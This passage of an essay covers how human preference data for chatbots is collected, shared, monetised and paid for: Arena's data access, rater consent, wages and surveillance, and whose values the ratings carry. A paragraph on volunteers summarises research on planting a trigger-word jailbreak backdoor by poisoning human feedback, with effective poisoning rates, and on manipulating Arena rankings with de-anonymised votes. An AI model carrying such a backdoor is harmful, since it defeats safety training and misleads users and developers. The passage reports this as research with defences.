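The table compares five releases. LAION, a German non-profit, organised OpenAssistant. WildChat comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and university researchers, who offered free ChatGPT access to people willing to have their chats published. Arena is a website where visitors vote between two models' answers.

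| Dataset | Size | Contributors | Languages | Consent | Licence | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data (2022) | About 170,000 comparisons | Crowdworkers in the US | English | Through paid tasks | MIT | Anthropic |
| OpenAssistant, first release (2023) | 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings | More than 13,500 volunteers | 35 | Volunteers joined a project meant for publication | Apache 2.0 | Nobody paid the volunteers |
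| WildChat (2024) | 1 million conversations, no ratings | About 200,000 internet addresses | 68 | Users agreed before chatting | ODC-BY | Ai2 covered the cost of the chats |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | 40,476 comparisons | More than 6,400 paid raters | English and 13 others | Raters through vendors; users whose prompts it reused were not asked again | CC BY 4.0 | NVIDIA |
| Arena's July 2025 release | About 140,000 conversations with votes | Unpaid visitors | Many | Users accept terms that allow publication | CC BY 4.0 | Nobody paid the voters |

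All five licences allow commercial use. Arena's release, whose licence is listed in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, covers votes from April to July 2025 (LMArena, 2025). WildChat is more a source of prompts than of feedback, and NVIDIA drew on it for HelpSteer3. Other releases, such as Community Alignment and PRISM, serve narrower research purposes. PRISM links ratings to raters' backgrounds.

Anthropic's data has barely changed since its release, and OpenAssistant closed in 2023 after publishing a second version of its dataset. The other three datasets come from organisations that still release data. Ai2 enlarged WildChat to about 4.8 million conversations in 2025, NVIDIA has published a series of HelpSteer datasets, and Arena says it releases data periodically.

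Developers of several well-known models used these releases. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2 partly on Anthropic's comparisons. Ai2's Tülu 3 used conversations from OpenAssistant and WildChat, while NVIDIA used HelpSteer data for its Nemotron models. For Gemma 2, Google used prompts from a million conversations that Arena's founders had released without users' votes. These models are mostly from 2023 and 2024, and the comparisons behind them rank answers that look weak today, though the prompts and human-written answers remain more useful.

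### How volunteers' votes became a company's asset

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project by LMSYS, a group of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and their collaborators. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site turns the votes into a ranking using the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use for reward models.

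Chatbot Arena collected about 53,000 votes in its first three months. LMSYS (2023) then published 33,000 conversations with votes, noting that Meta had reportedly spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2 and kept it private. By April 2025, the project had released 1.5 million prompts for research and run more than 300 tests of unreleased models, according to LMArena (2025).

The organisers turned the project into a company that same month. Reuters reported in January 2026 that the company's valuation had tripled to $1.7 billion in about eight months. By June its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Voters can use the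 models for free, but voting gives them no share of the company and no say in how it is run.

For some time, developers had been getting more of the data than the public. Under a policy LMSYS published (2024), a developer testing an unreleased model could receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million votes to see who received the most data. Many of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

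"The Leaderboard Illusion" estimated that OpenAI's models had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google's 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models 8.9%. Some of the gap arose because Arena showed certain models more often. On their busiest days, individual Google and OpenAI models appeared in up to 34% of votes, while the highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%.

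Technical arrangements widened the gap. A developer that connects its own model to Arena sees every prompt visitors send it. If another company hosts the model, the developer may have to rely on public releases or request 20% of the data involving its models. Developers can also collect more data by entering several versions of a model. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

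Singh and colleagues measured the value of Arena data by training three copies of a small model with different amounts of it. They tested the copies against one of Meta's models on 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the time, while the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Arena data seems to teach a model to do well on Arena's kind of question, which is valuable to a developer that wants to rank higher on the leaderboard.

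Arena replied that this experiment used a fixed set of questions and no human votes, so it could not show a 112% gain on the live site. That objection is fair, but Singh and colleagues also found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January, so recent data would probably help a developer on the live site too.

Arena also objected that the study undercounted open models, which by Arena's figures took part in 40.9% of votes. That is close to the study's own total of 38.6% for its two groups of open models. Arena was objecting to the lower figure for fully open-source models alone. On private testing, Arena said that any developer could submit as many versions as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Letting every developer do this still favours those with many models to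 submit.

The most damaging complaint was that developers could test many versions and publish only the best. If 27 identical models were scored with a standard error of six points, the highest score would be about 12 points too high. Arena calculated a similar boost of about 11 points after 50 tests, and said it would disappear as new votes came in. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the unpublished scores, from which the public could have learned how often a developer's models fell short.

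Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, now provides for a public list of retired models and marks scores from private tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers can still test several versions privately. The policy says Arena shares conversation data with developers to help improve their models, and it no longer mentions a 20% limit. Arena releases "portions" of the data to the public.

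In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed releasing all of Arena's data. This would let every developer train on the same votes, whereas limiting how much each can collect would preserve the advantage of those who collected earlier. Arena could probably keep much of its business, because developers would still pay to test new models on new questions, but it would lose any revenue from early or exclusive access to the conversations.

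### Who gains from free data

Rich developers are well placed to benefit from open data because they have the computers and staff to use it. Meta added Anthropic's public comparisons to more than a million of its own, which it kept private. Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the Llama 2 team had wanted to share its training data but the lawyers refused. Garrido-Merchán describes this as ordinary free-riding, in which the users with the most resources take the most and contribute the least to upkeep.

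Free-riding harms an open dataset less than it harms a shared pasture, since Meta's use left the data intact for everyone else. A small laboratory that cannot spend $500,000 on a batch of comparisons may also gain more from a free batch than Meta does. Free-riding becomes a problem when nobody pays for maintenance and the volunteers leave.

Reciprocal licences are meant to make users give something back. A share-alike licence, for example, requires anyone who publishes an improved version of a dataset to release it on the same terms. A stricter version could require companies that train on the ratings to contribute ratings of their own. But copyright does not protect bare rankings, so such a licence may not bind a company that gets them from someone else's copy. A contract signed before download is stronger, but it makes the dataset less open. Another model is the Wikimedia Foundation's,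 which provides Wikipedia's articles for free but charges large companies for a faster and more reliable supply.

Free data can also hurt people trying to sell their own. Vincent, Prewitt and Li argued that cheap copying drives the price of information towards zero, and a good free dataset can reduce it to zero immediately. If volunteers published ten thousand careful ratings of medical answers, the hypothetical nurses' cooperative would find it harder to sell its ratings.

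Banning such gifts would be a poor solution, since the volunteers have as much right to give their work away as the nurses have to sell theirs. It would help more if the cooperative sold its comparisons for a year and then published them. By then they would have lost most of their value for training, but researchers could still use them to check whose judgements a model had learned from. A public catalogue of the data that is already free would also help paid raters see which of their skills they can still sell.

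### Who volunteers, and what they add

Volunteers tend to resemble one another. In a survey of 226 OpenAssistant contributors, 89% were men and the median age was 26. English and Spanish made up about 71% of the messages, although the project accepted 35 languages. Arena's visitors are disproportionately software developers. Singh and colleagues cite an analysis of the 33,000 conversations released in 2023, which found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

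A project can recruit through community groups, set quotas as the Montréal trial did, or pay people from groups that rarely volunteer. But paying people changes the character of a volunteer project and requires funding. A project can at least publish a summary of who took part.

Anyone can join an open project, including people who want to damage it. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr tested one such attack in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023). They added a secret word to some prompts in Anthropic's data and marked the harmful answer as the better one. Poisoning 0.5% of the data cut a reward model's accuracy at spotting harmful answers from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Corrupting the finished language model was harder and required poisoning about 5% of the data, which would be a lot of records to slip into a large dataset unnoticed.

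Votes on a public website are easier to manipulate. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, including founders of Arena, showed in 2025 that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous answer more than 95% of the time. In their simulations, roughly a thousand votes could change a model's place in the ranking. Arena worked with them on defences, such as bot detection and limits on suspicious voting.

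Careless ratings are a more ordinary problem, and private vendors have it too, as the padded Chinese order showed. Anthropic found that its researchers agreed with its raters only about 63% of the time. An open project can test its members' work, as a cooperative would, and keep a version history to remove everything a bad contributor added. It can also give members more responsibility as their track record improves. Publishing the data lets more people look for strange patterns, but it also shows attackers which of their records survived.

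### What published conversations reveal

People tell chatbots things they would not post in public, even when they have agreed to have their chats published. *Trust No Bot* (2024), by Niloofar Mireshghallah and colleagues, found personally identifiable information in 48% of translation requests in WildChat, where users had often pasted in somebody else's text. Users also described drug habits and sexual preferences. Software that looks for names and phone numbers would miss many of these passages.

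Arena uses automated tools to remove personal and sensitive data from conversations before sharing them, and tells users that this prevents anyone from linking the data to them. No automated tool can guarantee that. Ratings can identify people even without any text. In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that eight film ratings with approximate dates were enough to pick out 99% of the people in a dataset Netflix had published without names. Hundreds of ratings of chatbot answers on politics and religion could identify a rater in a similar way.

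Giving each judgement a new random code would prevent anyone from linking a rater's judgements, but researchers could no longer see how often one person had voted or whether a few raters had decided most of the contested questions. Controlled access avoids some of this conflict. A project could publish the instructions, the prompts it had checked by hand and totals for each group of raters, and let approved researchers study the linked records on a secure server. Ai2 already does something simpler with WildChat by making people request the version that contains toxic conversations.

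Projects can also ask for permission more carefully. Public AI, a service that gives people access to publicly funded models, says in its *Terms and Privacy* that chats go into a shared data pool only if the user explicitly opts in. This protects users better than a general clause in the terms, but it doesn't protect the people whose letters users ask the model to translate.

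## Whether raters and users have consented and been fairly paid

A rater who accepts a task agrees to do some work for some money. The developer usually also wants permission to keep using or even sell the result, and to let it influence how a model answers other people. Someone could grant one of these and refuse the others. The rater who preferred the balanced answer about beef might enjoy comparing answers but object if OpenAI sold the record to a meat company, or not want to influence what a chatbot tells strangers about their diet.

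### What raters agree to

People can agree to a task only if they know roughly what it involves. Scale AI told the news agency AFP that it warns workers before they see sensitive topics and lets them stop a task at any time (Rojas, *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, October 2025). Workers suing the company say they had to chat with a bot about suicide and murder without adequate safeguards. Vendors also often withhold the purpose of the work, as Mercor did with Katya, the former journalist.

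Raters usually have to permit reuse of their work as a condition of the job. Under the privacy policy that Outlier adopted in September 2025, Scale can use information about raters' activity, including the feedback they write, to improve its own products and its customers'. Scale relies on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that lets a company weigh its needs against people's rights instead of asking for their consent. European raters can object to this use, but they gave no separate consent that they could withdraw.

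The policy does not provide for asking raters whether they want to shape a model's values. Workers rarely approve the uses of what they make, and a developer could argue that raters need not either. But workers in a paint factory know they are making paint, and raters should at least learn what kind of model their work will train and whether the developer wants their own opinions or a faithful application of its rules. Someone following NVIDIA's guidelines might pick the shorter of two answers about beef to break a tie, and it would be wrong to treat that choice as a view on eating meat.

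Withdrawing a rating does little once a model has been trained on it, because deleting the rating doesn't remove its influence from the model. A developer could announce when training will begin and accept withdrawals until then. Vendors already know who rated what, so they could find the records. The developer might have to buy some replacement ratings, but that expense seems tolerable if it gives raters a choice that has some effect.

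A rater who needs the money can still give meaningful consent, since otherwise hardly anyone could consent to a job. It is more worrying when a company changes the terms after people have spent unpaid hours qualifying for the work. Eastern Eye reported allegations that recruiters for Scale's platforms had promised higher pay than workers were later offered. Scale disputed the allegations.

### Hourly rates and actual earnings

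*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 2025) gives unusually detailed figures for the United States. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a branch of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, which campaigns against inequality in the technology industry, surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them between April and July 2025. They recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The sample includes search raters, writers and safety evaluators as well as people who judge chatbots.

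The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% received any pay for time when no tasks were available. Someone who earned the median wage for 29 hours and waited another eight unpaid would average $11.76 an hour. A quarter of the sample relied on public assistance such as Medicaid.

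The figures may be worse elsewhere. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites an estimate that platform workers work 7.8 unpaid hours for every 14.8 paid ones. At that ratio, an advertised rate of $40 an hour comes to about $26. An Outlier worker in India told AlgorithmWatch that they earned $20 to $30 for three days of comparing pairs of model answers, but that Outlier suspended their account for an alleged policy breach and paid them nothing.

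Specialists can earn far more. Rojas reported that in October 2025 Outlier was advertising $30 to $50 an hour for experts in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish. Mercor said that month that its contractors averaged more than $85 an hour. That average can include some very well-paid doctors and lawyers, and it doesn't show how many hours of work contractors get. An hourly rate is also a poor guide to a rater's income if the vendor can end the project the next day. In November Mercor ended a large project that had paid $21 an hour and invited its workers to join a similar one at $16.

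*'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that data workers in Kenya often earn just a few dollars a day. Many of them label images or moderate content instead of rating chatbots. The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group with about 800 members in late 2025, campaigns for better pay, mental health care and an end to harsh secrecy agreements. Rojas reported that Remotasks, another Scale platform, paid about one US cent for tasks that could take several hours. Scale says its hourly rates are at least the minimum wage wherever it operates. Both accounts could be true only if such tasks are exceptions or Scale counts hours differently from the workers.

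Scale and the association also disagree about how the work ended. Kenyan labellers say that Remotasks cut off their access in March 2024 while it still owed them money. Scale says it closed accounts for breaking its rules and paid for every completed task. The Kenyan evidence comes mainly from organisers and from workers willing to talk, so it shows that very low pay happens but not how common it is. Secrecy agreements make better evidence hard to collect. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan data worker in Colombia, told AFP that one employer had failed to pay her about $900, but she could not name it because of an agreement she had signed.

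Many raters still like the work, or would if it paid better. In the American survey, 34% reported a disability, and interviewees valued being able to work from home, take breaks and fit tasks around treatment or family. One contractor on Google projects had switched to online work after three bouts of Covid, each with worse lasting symptoms. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* reports that in a larger survey, of more than 5,000 people on European platforms, many were highly educated and some were migrants or combined the work with caring for relatives. A reform that replaced this work with fixed office shifts would harm some of the people it was meant to help.

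This flexibility has limits. Scale says contributors choose when and how much they work. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years, replies that people work when the platform has tasks for them. Workers told him of bonuses of $100 to $200 for finishing 200 tasks in 24 hours. Earning one means finishing a task about every seven minutes without sleep, which is hard to combine with caring for a child.

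### The complaints against Outlier

On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale, each on behalf of one Outlier worker. Two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They concern online tracking, identity checks and requests for data, as set out in noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, explains that Scale has no main base in the EU, so no single regulator can take charge of all five.

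The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers followed people as they worked, some recording keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026) reports that researchers at DiPLab, the Paris group where Le Bonniec works, found they could turn the resulting file into a video of a whole work session. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the Dutch complaint includes a record of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026, which shows connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics companies.

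Workers also had to send identity documents and videos of their faces to a verification company, Persona. The complaints describe these checks as invasive and say Outlier repeated them without explanation. From December 2025 to May 2026, four workers requested the data Outlier held on them. Outlier answered none of these requests, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaints.

Scale called the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" the next day. It said that it discloses its practices and that they require contributors' consent. It said it uses the tools to verify identities, prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people accurately. It also described a separate screen-recording tool, used on some projects, that contributors switch on themselves.

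Fraud is a problem for Outlier. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts that lets people do tasks under somebody else's name. A developer paying for the views of French doctors has good reason to want proof that they came from French doctors. This is a reason to check identities, perhaps more than once, but it does not explain why LinkedIn or Facebook would need to know which page a rater is looking at.

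Scale claims that raters consent, but its own notice on screen monitoring, dated August 2026, weakens that claim. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the two. In the notice, Scale says that it relies on legitimate interests under the GDPR, not consent. The tool can take a picture of the screen about once a minute, including any other tabs and private messages that are open. Scale normally deletes the pictures after seven days. Raters may refuse monitoring, but then they cannot start or continue paid sessions on monitored projects and can work only on unmonitored ones, if there are any.

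The notice covers only the screen recorder, so it is unclear from the notice what the other trackers collected. Scale says the recorder can capture keystrokes only when they appear on the screen. For the face checks, Scale's contributor policy also cites legitimate interest. That looks insufficient, because the GDPR generally requires explicit consent, or one of a few narrow exceptions, before a company uses facial measurements to identify people. The policy offers an alternative method only "under certain circumstances".

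No regulator had reported a finding of wrongdoing by early November 2026. The access requests should be the easiest part to decide, because regulators would need to establish only that Outlier received them and did not reply in time. A company normally has one month to answer and can extend that by two months if a request is complex.

### How African moderators obtained their own contracts

Data requests can produce useful evidence when companies do answer them. For *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) helped five moderators in Kenya and Nigeria request their data from two outsourcing companies. Three had worked for Teleperformance, based in Paris, and two for Sama, an American company with an office in the Netherlands. The moderators took part as researchers and are named as co-authors.

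They argued that the GDPR applied because the companies operated in Europe and data flowed through those operations. The companies replied to the requests without a court deciding whether the law required them to.

The process took from November 2024 to March 2025. Teleperformance's online form did not let people request access and a portable copy at the same time, and the company sent one worker a link that did not work. Some requests needed up to three follow-ups. Four of the five workers eventually received a contract or a letter setting out their terms, and the two who had worked for Sama also received their secrecy agreements. None had received these documents when they were hired.

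The documents show that the moderators could have learned little about the job from their contracts. Teleperformance hired one of them as a "Swahili customer representative" and said the work would only involve translation. The person ended up moderating content and training new staff, which meant exposure to potentially traumatic material. A Sama document described another moderator's duties in terms of helping "our community" and never used the words "content moderation".

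Teleperformance paid two of the moderators 30,000 and 36,000 Kenyan shillings a month, or about $230 and $280. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of salary for meeting targets that the contracts did not specify. Sama's secrecy agreements lasted five years after the job ended and covered information about employees and the company's operations. Read literally, the agreements could stop moderators from telling a union how many hours they had worked.

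The study covered only five people, too few to represent the industry, and Tighanimine and colleagues offer it as a proof of concept. Moderators also do a different job from people who rank chatbot answers. But raters whose employers have similar ties to Europe could use the same method without owning any of the data they produce, and the researchers have published a template for the request. The method's main weakness is that the moderators had expert help, and most workers would probably have given up at the broken link.

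### Users as unpaid raters

Chatbot users supply feedback without a contract or pay, and many do not know they are doing it. In 2025, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies used people's chats for training by default.

Anthropic had only recently joined them. Before August 2025 it did not train on consumers' chats unless they opted in or sent feedback, except for some chats it had flagged for safety review. It then asked users to choose whether to allow training by 28 September, a deadline it later extended to 8 October. The pop-up had a large button to accept the new terms and a smaller switch for training that was already on. Leaving the switch on let Anthropic keep a user's chats for up to five years instead of 30 days. The change covered both free and paid personal plans.

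The table gives the settings for personal accounts as the companies described them in late 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally did not train on business customers' chats unless the customers agreed.

| Chatbot | Setting for a new user | How to refuse | What refusing does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Training on | A switch in the settings | Chats on which the user clicks a thumb up or down |
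| Claude (Anthropic) | A choice at sign-up, with training switched on | The same switch, then or later | Chats sent with feedback, and training that has already begun |
| Gemini (Google) | Training on for adults | Turning off saved activity | Chats that human reviewers have already seen, which Google keeps for up to three years |
| Meta AI | Training on | An objection form in Europe; no general switch in the United States | Training that has already happened |

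Giving feedback is an important exception to opting out of training. Someone who has turned off training in ChatGPT and then gives an answer a thumbs down may send OpenAI the entire conversation to train on. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user gives feedback, and may train on it. The companies disclose this, and some users surely want their complaint to improve the model. But a person who clicks because an answer about their divorce was useless may not realise that they are also sending the details of the divorce. Asking users when they click whether to send only the rating or the conversation too would solve most of this problem.

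Few people change default settings, so a user who leaves the switch on may have decided to help or may never have opened the menu. Developers could find out which by offering two equally prominent buttons with neither selected in advance. They would probably get less data and a less varied group of contributors, but they could honestly say that those contributors had chosen to take part.

Asking users properly for consent would be more useful than paying them. To use invented numbers, if a feedback click were worth ten cents to a developer and someone clicked 20 times a year, the fair payment would be two dollars. The sum would have to be far larger to matter to most people. Free users also get a service in return. Subscribers have a better complaint, because they pay for the chatbot and still supply feedback. A developer could address that complaint at little expense by leaving training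 off for them.

### Remedies that do not need a new owner

Changing who owns the data would not by itself fix low pay or intrusive monitoring. A cooperative could still leave its members unpaid while they wait for work, a public trust would still have to check that its raters were real, and the volunteers who built OpenAssistant earned nothing. Most of the remedies for raters' working conditions could take effect while developers keep ownership of the data.

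A wage floor is the simplest of them. Anthropic told AFP that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers, a dollar more than the median in the American survey. But if a floor covers only time spent on tasks, a vendor can meet it and still pay people badly. A rater with 29 paid hours at $16 and eight hours of unpaid waiting earns $12.54 an hour. A useful floor would cover required training and any waiting the vendor demands. Vendors might then limit how many people can log in at once, which would make the work less flexible, so they should not have to pay people who merely leave a page open.

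Developers could afford higher wages in many cases. Mercor passes about two-thirds of its revenue to workers. If a vendor with the same split raised pay by a third on a $500,000 batch and kept the same dollar amount for itself, the batch would cost about $110,000 more. The larger risk is that the buyer moves the work somewhere cheaper. Tech Policy Press reported that Google ended its contract with the vendor Appen after American workers had asked for a raise from $10 to $14 an hour. A wage floor that applied to all of a developer's vendors, in every country, would remove much of the incentive to move the work, though it would need to reflect local prices.

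Raters can enforce a wage floor only if they can talk about what they earn. Limits on secrecy clauses could let them discuss pay, hours, safety and the general nature of their work, while prompts and unreleased model answers stayed confidential. Developers would lose little that they value. American law already protects most private-sector employees who discuss their pay with one another, but not independent contractors, who made up about a fifth of the union's sample.

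Raters may be afraid to complain about their pay or conditions even when the law protects them. In September 2025 GlobalLogic, a company that helps to train Google's Gemini, dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay and called for better conditions. One of them, Andrew Lauzon, had joined the Alphabet Workers Union to campaign for sick leave and affordable health care. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and Google told AFP that GlobalLogic was responsible for its own workers' conditions. The timing does not prove retaliation, but other raters could easily infer it and keep quiet. A developer could reduce this fear by requiring vendors to give reasons for dismissals and by letting workers appeal directly to the developer.

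Unions could also use data rights on behalf of groups of workers. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, studied ten EU countries and found weak enforcement at work in all of them. Most cases concerned familiar matters such as security cameras and company email. The GDPR lets a non-profit bring a complaint on a person's behalf, as noyb did. It also allows countries to let such groups act without a named worker, but few have fully done so. Gaudio and Nogarede want the EU to require every member country to allow this. That would help raters considerably, because nobody would have to risk losing an account to challenge a tracker that affects thousands of people.

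The EU's Platform Work Directive goes further for people whose work a digital platform organises. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. If the facts show that a platform controls the work, the directive presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It gives workers' representatives rights to information about automated monitoring and requires a human to decide on suspensions. It also bans platforms from collecting data while people are not working or offering to work, and requires them to provide a private channel through which workers can contact one another. That channel could matter a good deal to raters who are scattered across a continent and have no shared workplace.

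It is less clear how much the directive will help raters in practice. Leila Chaibi, a member of the European Parliament who helped pass it, told AFP that it does not mention click workers. But its definition of a platform covers paid work done entirely online, so Outlier's European raters have a good argument that it protects them. They would still have to show that Scale controls their work enough to trigger the presumption. The raters could cite the monitoring, bonuses and automatic suspensions as evidence of control, while Scale could cite their freedom to log off.

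The directive does not ban checking a worker's face against their own identity card, so Persona's checks could continue if they met the GDPR's conditions. It covers only work done in the EU, which leaves out raters in Kenya and India. Where a country has missed the deadline, a worker generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company until that country has a law implementing it.

Reuse is harder to deal with while developers keep exclusive control, though contracts could solve much of the problem. A vendor could put a plain label on each task stating the type of customer, whether the customer may resell the ratings, and whether the ratings will be used to train a model or only to test one. Raters could then filter out uses they dislike, much as they already choose between subjects. The label would have to bind the customer, and someone would have to check that the customer complied.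 A rater who wants a share of later profits needs a different contract or a different owner, since none of these protections provides for payment after the task is over.

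## Whose values the ratings carry, and by what right

A developer could pay its raters well, tell them exactly how it will use their work, and still struggle to explain to a cattle farmer why those people should influence what a chatbot says about beef. The explanation it owes the farmer depends on what the raters are meant to contribute.

### Three roles for a rater

In one of the three roles Coyne distinguishes, raters stand in for the designers, who would rank every answer themselves if they had time. The raters should therefore try to choose as the designers would, and the designers have no reason to keep a ranking they think is wrong.

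Raters who give evidence know something the designers don't. A nurse can tell the designers whether a dose is safe. Members of the public can help show what a community finds offensive, either because they are good judges of other people's views or because they belong to a representative sample. Designers would be irrational to ignore this evidence, though they could override it if they had better evidence.

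When raters have authority, their choices count because of who made them, much as votes do, whether or not the choices are correct. Coyne thinks no single rater has this authority, but a group could have it if it were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer had agreed to follow its decisions. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature".

The table shows how each role changes the work, using Coyne's sample questions adapted to the beef example. Evidence has two rows because facts and public opinion need different raters.

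| Role | Whom to choose | What to ask | How to check the ratings | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who tend to agree with the designers | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own rankings, or with one another | One verdict per comparison; disagreement counts as error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Given what you know, which answer is accurate about beef and the climate? | See whether knowledgeable raters agree | Usually one verdict |
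| Evidence about public opinion | A representative sample, or good judges of public opinion | Which answer would most people find fair? | Not by agreement, because people's views differ | Keep the percentage who chose each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Which answer should the chatbot give? | Not by agreement with the designers or one another | By a fair voting rule, with majority vote as a starting point |

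A check that improves the data for one role can ruin it for another. Removing raters who often disagree with the staff makes sense if their job is to extend the staff's judgement. If their job is to represent the public, it is like removing voters from the electoral roll for supporting the wrong party. Coyne considers it flatly inconsistent to combine extension with authority. Evidence and authority can go together, as in a jury, whose verdict counts both because it tends to be right and because the jurors were drawn at random.

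Coyne therefore recommends different rating processes for different qualities. The designers can decide style, because a company has a reputation to protect and perhaps a right to choose how its product sounds. Raters should judge answers about drug doses against the evidence. Questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree may need a representative group with the authority to decide them.

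It isn't always obvious which role a question calls for. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but would still seek democratic input on whether the chatbot should refuse to give it. A critic could reply that a majority has no right to stop a chatbot from stating a fact. The beef question is mixed too, since scientists can measure what cattle do to the climate but not whether killing them is wrong. Whoever decides which role each question calls for has a good deal of power before any rating begins.

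### InstructGPT, Anthropic and "responsibility laundering"

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT with about 40 contractors found through Scale AI and the freelance site Upwork. Applicants ranked answers and flagged sensitive text, and OpenAI generally wanted them to agree with its researchers at least 75% of the time. The researchers wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledged that they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

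Coyne classes this as extension, but OpenAI also asked applicants which cultural groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, which was a way of finding knowledge its researchers lacked. That question was inconsistent with the agreement test, on which an applicant would have scored worse for spotting an insult the researchers had missed.

OpenAI's customers also influenced the model, because they supplied most of the prompts in the comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues noted that these customers were not representative even of people who use language models. For most of the project, OpenAI chose them from a waiting list that began with its own employees, which favoured people in the employees' networks.

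Anthropic treated the raters behind its 2022 release of comparisons more like witnesses. It let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned only a few for very poor work. Coyne classes such ratings as evidence. On that reading, the low agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters is not necessarily a fault, since raters who always agreed with the researchers would add nothing new, though carelessness could still explain some of the disagreement. Anthropic also discussed hard cases with its raters on Slack, which Coyne thinks made their judgement less independent, though perhaps unavoidably.

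Both companies chose raters for their performance, not as representatives of anyone, so neither group had authority in Coyne's sense. Many raters may not have known which role they were playing. OpenAI told its raters to make sure answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whether to judge this by company policy, their own values or those of their community. Coyne finds similar gaps in many published instructions and suspects these gaps partly explain why raters so often disagree.

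Coyne describes a more serious problem, "responsibility laundering," in which a developer claims that its raters gave independent evidence or held authority but keeps much of the control itself. Suppose a developer announced that the public had decided how its chatbot should discuss beef, but had first dismissed every rater who disagreed with its staff. The public would appear to share the blame for a bad answer, even though the developer had made most of the decisions. OpenAI avoided this with InstructGPT by stating plainly whose preferences its raters were following.

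### What each role implies for control of the data

Coyne writes about how to design training, not about who should hold the data, so the implications here are an inference.

If raters are applying the designers' judgement, the developer has a strong claim to control the records, because it needs to correct rankings that depart from its policy and discard careless ones. The raters may still deserve a share of later income, but they have little claim to decide what the model should say.

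If raters give evidence, who owns their ratings matters less than whether outsiders can inspect them. A hospital considering a chatbot would want to know how many nurses approved the chatbot's advice on doses, how many disagreed and what qualifications they had. The developer could keep the records as long as independent experts could examine them, including any ratings it had excluded. If the ratings were meant as evidence of public opinion, the experts would also need to know how the developer recruited its raters.

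If raters hold authority, the developer is a poor custodian of their ratings because it has a stake in the result. A public trust could keep the original records and publish the totals. A raters' cooperative would be less suitable, because members of a representative panel act on behalf of the public and don't own the decision afterwards. The developer would also have to accept the result, since an independent count achieves little if the developer can ignore it.

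### Who has done the rating

Of the 19 InstructGPT raters who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly nine in ten had a degree. The largest national groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. Over 96% of the training material was in English. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons, so it had no record of where a second person would have disagreed on those. When OpenAI did compare its raters, they agreed about 73% of the time.

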